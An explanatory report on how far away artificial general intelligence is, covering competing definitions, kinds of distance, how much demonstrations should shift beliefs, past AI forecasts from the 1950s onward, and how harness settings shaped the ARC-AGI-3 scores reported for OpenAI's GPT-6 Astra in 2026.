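# How far away is artificial general intelligence? The evidence from demonstrations, claims and single breakthroughs

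## What "near" and "far" mean, and how evidence bears on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a speech transcriber, which does only one thing. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's use, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). For years the term was associated with a small, unfashionable group of researchers. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Musser writes that it has steered trillions of dollars of investment.

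To judge how far away AGI is, people look at striking demonstrations, test scores, AI performance on paid work, theories announced as the missing piece, and expert expectations. None of this evidence settles much until they say what would count as AGI and what kind of distance they mean.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". In the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold,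 and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Their claims therefore can't be shown to be wrong, which is a reason to give them little weight.

### Three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (no person directing each step). The definition is attractive because paid work can be observed. Read literally, though, it covers plumbing and nursing, which need a body. In the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company had closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also object that some marks of intelligence have no clear price, and that economic value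 appears only once somebody deploys a system, which law or custom may prevent.

A second definition, proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Definition of AGI*, leaves out economic value. It requires an AGI to at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They object to economic definitions because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. To make their definition testable, they draw on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The ten abilities they chose are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, speed, the processing of images and of sounds, and three kinds of memory: working memory, storing new information for the long term, and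 retrieving it later. Each counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% is AGI. The equal weights are a choice, as they concede, and other weights would give different totals.

In Google DeepMind's scheme, Morris and colleagues grade a system by performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), without setting a single point at which AGI is reached. The table gives their levels above "No AI", with the examples they chose in 2023.

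| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
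| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

A general system earns a level by reaching the minimum on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better on some and worse on a few. From "Competent" upwards, "skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. A system's written English is therefore compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers, which makes the bar higher than it looks. In DeepMind's 2026 follow-up, Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems instead with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The median member of that group would lack specialist skills such as tax law, so "better than the median person" means different things in the two DeepMind papers.

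The scheme is cruder on generality, with only two categories, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

### One system, several verdicts

Verdicts on the language models of 2023 differed in this way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that the models were AGI, because they could discuss almost anything and do things nobody had trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agreed about the breadth but put the models on the lowest level, "Emerging", because a system that is unreliable at writing code or doing mathematics doesn't perform well enough to rank higher. Both sides had much the same facts about the models, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used a definition that didn't require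 a minimum level of performance.

The three definitions above can disagree just as sharply. A system could equal a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks's abilities but have no professional training. It would score 100% and be AGI by that definition. It wouldn't be AGI by the Charter's definition, at least until it had learned some trades, because it wouldn't outperform people at most paid work. Employers pay for surgeons, machinists and accountants, and a typical well-educated adult is none of these. The system might also miss DeepMind's "Competent" level, which compares it with people who already have the skill.

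Now imagine the reverse, a system that does most office, technical and scientific work better than the people now employed to do it, but forms no lasting memories and rereads a huge file of notes each morning. It meets the Charter's definition if "work" means desk work. It can't score above 90% on Hendrycks's scale. Whether it meets DeepMind's definition depends on whether rereading notes counts as learning new skills, which Morris and colleagues require for generality.

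It is an open question whether anyone could build this second system. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the two definitions converge in practice, because a system without lasting memory would fail at too many jobs. But if good notes are enough, a company could announce AGI under its own charter while its product still failed a memory test that most adults pass.

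In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, Ethan Mollick judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against two definitions of AGI. He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and finds the model "almost" there. He also asked it to set up a business that would need twenty minutes of his time a month, and was impressed by the plan. But if AGI means running a business consistently and independently, he writes, "we are likely not there yet".

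### Three kinds of distance

Even with a definition fixed, someone who says that AGI is far off may mean that current systems still fail at much of what people can do, that nobody yet knows how to build some necessary part, or that AGI is many years away. People switch between these meanings without noticing, usually from the first to the last.

The gap in abilities can shrink even if the missing ideas have not been found. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) a total score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, but gave both zero for long-term memory storage. The models had improved at mathematics, reading, and handling images and sound, but not at continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after a system has gone into use.

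The reverse can also happen. If a researcher published a working method for lasting memory tomorrow, the list of missing ideas would be shorter by one, but no model would score higher until somebody trained a new one with the method. The number of years remaining can also change while the list stays the same. Engineers might solve the same problems sooner if investors doubled their spending, while a chip shortage or a government ban would delay them.

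So one should be careful with fractions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in the subtitle of their essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that "we're already halfway to AGI". Khoja is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The claim is true of the score, but it doesn't follow that half the ideas have been found, or that the second half will take as long as the first. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the separate score on each ability.

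The number of years until AGI also depends on whether the definition requires the system to be in use. Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. A person waiting for AGI to change the labour market is waiting for a later event.

### Three sizes of advance

To count missing ideas one needs some notion of how big an idea is. Khoja and Hiscott offer three sizes.

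The smallest is routine research and engineering, which they call "business-as-usual". For example, they think models are weak at hearing and speech largely because the big companies have had other priorities, and that known training techniques, better-labelled recordings and shorter delays would close much of the gap. Scaling mostly belongs here too, even though its results can be very large, because it improves a system with more computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) while the method stays largely the same.

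The standard breakthrough comes next, for example the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

The largest size of advance is the paradigm shift, which reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did. The transformer is a neural network design from 2017 that learns how the words in a passage relate to one another, and present language models use it. "Pretrained" means that the network first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text before it is applied to particular tasks.

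The scale is useful, but it has no units, and people mostly apply it in hindsight, based on what an advance turned out to do. Even then, it can be unclear where an advance belongs. Khoja and Hiscott expect routine work to keep improving visual reasoning. They cite a subset of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, on which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and the first such models appeared between those two dates, so some of this "routine" gain may well come from the breakthrough of 2024.

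People also disagree about how large the same gap is. In October 2025, when Khoja and Hiscott were writing, the best models were only slightly better than chance at telling whether the events in a video were physically possible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that this kind of understanding may need more fundamental advances, while Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large gains. Since they agree that models fail at this now, another test showing the same failure would not help settle which view is right.

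The sizes matter for forecasts because routine work produces steady gains that one can extrapolate, with some risk, over the next few years, but nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that a single standard breakthrough remains, for continual learning. Getting a date from that conclusion requires a further assumption about how soon someone will find the idea.

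### How much should a feat change one's mind?

Whether a remarkable feat by an AI system is evidence that AGI is near depends on how likely the feat would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were still far away. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the feat favours "near" over "far". The natural test is to ask whether a system on the verge of AGI would do such a thing. The answer is nearly always yes, but it addresses only the first probability.

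Suppose a person has chosen a definition of AGI and a cutoff date for "near", and thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI would be near in 30 and far in 70. A system then performs a feat that had a 90% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it is far. The feat would happen in 27 of the 30 near worlds and 42 of the 70 far ones. Since 27 of those 69 worlds are near, the person should raise their estimate from 30% to about 39%.

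If the feat still has a 90% chance of happening when AGI is near, but only a 10% chance when it is far, it happens in 27 near worlds and 7 far ones. The probability that AGI is near, given the feat, is then 27 out of 34, or 79%.

In odds the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the feat = odds before the feat × likelihood ratio

The odds that AGI is near start at 30 to 70 in both cases, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in the first and 9 in the second. The feat is equally likely in both cases if AGI is near, so the ratios differ only because of how likely it would be if AGI were far. An impressive feat is strong evidence that AGI is near only if it would be unlikely with AGI still far away, and an audience watching a demonstration rarely stops to estimate that.

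Chess shows how wrong the estimate can be. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else, so the feat was achievable while AGI was still far away. Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue as "Exceptional Narrow AI". Anyone who had thought that only a broadly intelligent machine could beat the best human players would have had to take the win as a sign that AGI was close.

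Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between machine and human after each advance of this sort. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are right, but people who learn that a narrow method can do the job have a good reason to treat the feat as weaker evidence than they had supposed. However, someone who makes this revision after every success will never learn anything from them. Writing down both probabilities before the result comes in is a fair protection against that.

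Failures are also evidence, and sometimes stronger evidence than successes. Suppose the feat in the first invented case doesn't happen. It was missing from only 3 of the near worlds but from 28 of the far ones, so the belief drops from 30% to about 10%, a bigger change than success would have caused. This is often true of tests that a system far from AGI might easily pass. Morris and colleagues make a similar judgement about five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They say that failing some of the tasks may show that a system isn't AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

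Weak evidence can, in principle, add up. Ten feats with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the invented 30% to about 96%, provided the feats were independent of one another within each kind of world. AI feats rarely are. A language model that passes exams in law, medicine and history has drawn on the same body of training text each time, so multiplying the three ratios counts much of the same evidence three times.

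## Early demonstrations and the forecasts drawn from them

Since the first AI programs ran in the 1950s, well-informed people have watched machines do something remarkable and expected far more progress over the next decade or two than followed. The feats were mostly real, but observers tended to underestimate how much each one depended on the conditions in which it took place, and so how easily it could happen while AGI was still far away.

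### Puzzles, proofs and chess

In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw began writing programs that searched for solutions using heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to try first. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. They meant their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to handle any problem stated as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves. GPS compared its current position with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the rules didn't yet allow that move, making it possible became a new, smaller goal.

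GPS solved the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries, and other puzzles about as hard. But a person first had to put each puzzle into a form the program could use. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that this was the step that took insight. He also noted that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. The proofs by Simon and Newell's program were therefore weak evidence that they had found out how people think.

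Simon and Newell made their forecasts before GPS had solved much. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), an address Simon gave in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Simon told his audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would match the human mind's "in a visible future".

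The General Problem Solver set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. Newell conceded in 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. He spent much of his later career working on the inflexibility that had kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

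Dreyfus traced how the chess claims grew. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their unfinished chess program as "good in the opening". By 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven was telling a conference that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves. One reader of the articles about the program recalled on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed at the forecast because "I knew too much about chess". He could tell that a program might play legal, mediocre chess and still be far from a champion.

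The chess and mathematics forecasts came true about thirty years late. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Deep Blue's win also tested a belief, common among early researchers, that chess contained the core of human thinking, so whoever mastered it would have principles that carried over to everything else. IBM's engineers won by building special chips that let the machine examine about 200 million positions a second, and by working with grandmasters to tune the rules it used to judge them. Hardly any of this helped with other tasks, such as reading a newspaper or finding a cup in a kitchen.

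### A machine that learned, and one that conversed

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took a different approach with his perceptron, a simple neural network. Light sensors fed signals to a layer of units, and adjustable weights determined how much each unit's signal counted toward the final answer. When the answer was wrong, the system changed the weights and tried again. Rosenblatt first showed the perceptron to the public in Washington on 7 July 1958. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, that demonstration used a simulation running on a five-ton IBM mainframe. The simulation learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt's team didn't finish building the actual machine until the following year.

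A *New York Times* headline that month read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. An earlier report in the same newspaper said the Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Some of this came from Rosenblatt himself. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reports his claim that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line".

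A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights can only learn to separate two groups of examples if a straight line can divide them. It can't learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two lights is on, because no straight line separates those cases from the others. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of such limits in 1969, and funding for neural networks soon fell sharply. In the 1980s researchers found practical ways to train networks with several layers, which don't have this limit. Present language models descend from those networks.

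SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, looked more like a thinking machine than GPS or the perceptron. A person typed ordinary English, and the program moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a simulated table. It worked out what the word "it" referred to, asked which pyramid the person meant, and explained why it had moved something. But it contained only a few dozen facts, all about blocks. Winograd later told an interviewer that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that the program might well have failed on a question unlike those in it.

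His colleagues hoped to build a broad understanding from many such "micro-worlds". This failed because ordinary conversation doesn't stay inside one. A child who hears about a birthday party draws on knowledge of money, gifts, friendship and cake, and nobody could write all of that down in advance. In a review of past AI forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis recalling that MIT's laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. A few years later, as a graduate student there, Hillis saw that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

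### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought that all such forecasts rested on one mistake. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and he replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He later said that the name "first-step fallacy" came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen the mistake made in machine translation. Researchers there solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the "few" remaining were very hard. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on this research over ten years without getting good automatic translation.

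Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A system does a simple version of something that an AGI must do.
2. The simple version and the full ability differ only in degree, like a short walk and a long one.
3. The method behind the first success will go on working as the tasks get harder, at a cost people can afford.
4. Therefore more work of the same kind will reach the goal, and the pace so far shows roughly when.

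Dreyfus focused on the assumption that all intelligent activity lies on one scale, whereas most arguments about demonstrations concern whether the system did what its makers claimed. He quoted a 1963 anthology whose editors wrote of a "continuum of intelligence" and added that nobody had proved there was an insurmountable hurdle along it. But the lack of a proven hurdle doesn't show that the continuum exists. Dreyfus separated tasks with explicit rules, such as logic and noughts and crosses, from everyday activities such as using language, where the meaning of each part depends on the context. He argued that success at the first kind of task was no evidence about the second.

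Even if the tasks do lie on one scale, the argument can also fail because the amount of computation grows too quickly. Suppose every chess position offers thirty legal moves. A program that looks one move ahead for each player must consider 900 sequences, and one that looks three moves ahead for each must consider 729 million. A method that worked for the first case would soon become useless as the program looked further ahead. Faster chips and ways to discard bad moves eventually made deep search practical in chess, but nobody could have known this from the early programs.

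An early success doesn't establish how far off the goal is, but none of this shows that the goal is out of reach. Dreyfus claimed more than that. He classed translating between natural languages and recognizing varied and distorted patterns as wholly beyond digital computers, which now do both. He also expected good chess to require a human player's sense of the whole board, but Deep Blue played well without it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of a "Budget of Fallacies" of his own.

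Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", Dreyfus often meant one running the hand-written symbolic programs of the time, and was largely right about those. The kind of machine Dreyfus hoped for gives this reading some support. He quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that future computers might spread each function over many components, so that no single part did a simple, describable job. Neural networks are organised like that, but they run on ordinary digital hardware, whereas Dreyfus had expected to need "computers of an entirely different sort".

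### When the road is long but real

Driverless cars are a good test of how far to take Dreyfus's warning. In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that a computer steered for about 98% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves, and most of the route was highway. That year a team led by Ernst Dickmanns in Munich also sent a Mercedes to Denmark and back. Its computer controlled both speed and steering and could change lanes to overtake, while a person sat ready to take over.

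The computer did 98% of the steering, but a person had to steer for the remaining fifty miles or so, and a car with nobody at the wheel must cope with every mile. American drivers, including the drunk and the tired, have about one death for every 80 million miles they drive. Two or three thousand highway miles were too few to show whether a computer was close to that standard. In 2004, when the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, the best of them covered less than eight miles of a course of about 142. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year.

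Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said his team was committed to making sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence at sixteen. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

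By 2026 passengers in several large American cities could hail a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat, and Baidu ran a comparable service in China. These cars keep to areas the companies have chosen, and remote staff can advise a car when it gets stuck. A car that can drive itself wherever a person can drive is not yet available.

The 1995 trips were a real first step toward driverless cars, since holding a lane in traffic is part of driving and robotaxis do it too. But the forecasts failed, mainly because the original methods weren't enough for city streets. Engineers added laser scanners, detailed maps and neural networks trained on enormous amounts of driving, and spent years on rare events such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

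The history of self-driving cars is a reason to be patient about AGI more than to dismiss it, but the comparison favors the optimists. In 1995 people knew what driving was and could see that driving on a highway and on a city street were versions of the same task. It is much less clear that this is true of proving theorems and learning a job over several months.

### The radiologists

A forecast can also go wrong by confusing a task with the job that contains it. By 2016 neural networks were far better than older methods at recognising objects in photographs, and it was reasonable to expect them to do well on medical scans. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind that success, told a conference in Toronto that year that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that such systems would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might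 take ten.

Medical regulators have since approved hundreds of AI products for radiology, and in tests some match specialists at finding particular abnormalities. But the profession didn't shrink, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Most products look for one kind of finding, and their accuracy can fall when a hospital uses different scanners or treats different patients from those in the training data. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to surgeons and patients, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. If software makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may also order more scans.

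Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly defends his view of the technology, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. A hospital that followed that advice in 2016 would have been short of radiologists within a few years, because they take so long to train.

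### What Muehlhauser found

Cases like these raise the question of whether AI researchers are always too optimistic, and whether their current forecasts should be discounted. Muehlhauser investigated this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He focused on forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, which is close to what this report calls AGI. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context. He also asked what he would have believed at the time, given the available arguments.

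Optimism of this sort peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts publicly predicted human-level AI within the next couple of decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders, and investors mostly hoped for useful products. Confidence that AGI was near therefore came in one main wave that lasted less than twenty years, not in the repeated waves people often suppose.

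Later accounts have exaggerated even that wave of forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contains plain errors, including a reference to "Ronald Turing". In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because he went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage. This argument is not very convincing, because comparative advantage means being relatively better at some tasks than at others, and people would have it even if machines were better at every task.

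Muehlhauser drew no strong conclusion about later forecasts. Of the 65 published predictions in the collection he used, 46 came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The compilers had ties to some of these groups, and a search among ordinary machine-learning researchers might have found quite different views. Muehlhauser also called his own study incomplete and unsystematic.

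Muehlhauser thought he might have been swept up in the early excitement if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists like Simon. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have come closer to the view of Shannon, who in 1963 thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser admits that this is a guess made with hindsight, but it suggests that the better arguments were available at the time.

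### Which demonstrations people remember

The historical record is also skewed, because people don't remember successes and failures equally. A prediction that a machine will be world champion by 1967 is easy to quote when it fails. Most early AI papers made no prediction about human-level machines, and nobody collects those. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write their views down.

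Demonstrations that lead to useful technology also tend to disappear from the list, because people come to see the technology as ordinary. In 1957 a researcher expected a machine that could read a whole printed page within about two years, and by 1965 Dreyfus could cite this as another failed prediction. Reading printed pages is now a phone feature, and hardly anyone thinks of it as an AI demonstration that succeeded.

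Suppose that 20 out of 100 demonstrations eventually became widely used technology. If people start to see 15 of those as ordinary products, 85 remain on the list of "AI demonstrations", and only five of them succeeded. The success rate then appears to be 6% instead of 20%, even though every recorded fact is true.

The perceptron was a standard example of hype in the 1970s, but it is now seen as the ancestor of the most successful AI systems. Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy, found that the official history of the debate changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, even though what Rosenblatt had shown in 1958 had not changed.

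A survey avoids part of this problem because it records every respondent's answer before anyone knows who is right. The earliest one Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. These answers came near the end of the most optimistic period in the field's history, but they are much more cautious than the quotations now used to represent that period.

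## Test scores and ability profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It should be better evidence than a demonstration, because the people who run it settle the tasks and conditions in advance and count failures as well as successes. But the score still depends on the conditions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

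### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not by how many it already has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A person needs about half a minute per puzzle. AI systems mostly scored below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Reasoning models then raised scores quickly. In March 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind that take a person about five minutes each.

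ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use, at most, a handful of keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Players aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. They have to find out by trying things, then use what they have learned on harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers checked that random play would almost never win a level beyond the introductory one.

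The score depends on how many moves the player makes, compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A small bonus for beating the human figure can make up for slower levels, but not for levels the model never finishes.

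A total can therefore be hard to interpret. A score of about 63% could come from a model that gets stuck on the last level of nearly every game, from one that plays most games perfectly and makes no progress in the rest, or from one that finishes every game but takes about a quarter more moves than a person. The rule also has no penalty for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human figure for each level is the median result among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but under these rules one would expect an average well below 100%.

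When the benchmark came out, the best large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Yet in a trial contest the previous summer, a small neural network that learned which moves changed the picture had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that the low scores simply measured how far the large models were from human ability.

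### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must send it any information it needs about the game so far. This matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which produces most of its reasoning in private text before giving a short visible reply.

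In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it was in effect working out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

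OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best result, 99.9%, came with the adapter at a somewhat lower effort setting.

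Astra's scores at different reasoning settings help to explain the gap. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% when ARC Prize turned its reasoning effort off, but only 17.5% when the effort was "low". This is probably because a model with reasoning turned off has to do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does more of it in private reasoning, which the harness discards. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

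ARC Prize uses the two results to measure different things. The Standard figure compares models using the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter figure measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it.

So 62.7% is the number to use for comparing Astra with other models. Many news reports instead compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this too. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

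The adapter figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human testers also remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The comparison still isn't perfect, because the testers had no notepad and a person's memory of twenty minutes of play is much less exact than a computer record.

ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of harnesses at first, because people can put their own solutions into them. Researchers at Duke University built one after working on a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. To make the same point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. By contrast, OpenAI's two settings are available to any developer and contain nothing about these games, so the extra 37 points came from better memory, not from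 someone's hints. However, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't fully check how the model reached its answers.

Astra was efficient in its moves but expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### The claims of September 2026

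Brockman posted on the day of the release that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum for the test to separate strong systems. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that, when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "it might be about this model". He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer to fill in forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages. In an interview he went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang, who agreed that AGI had arrived, runs a major partner of OpenAI.

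ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a saturated score wouldn't prove that a model was AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of what people deal with is open-ended.

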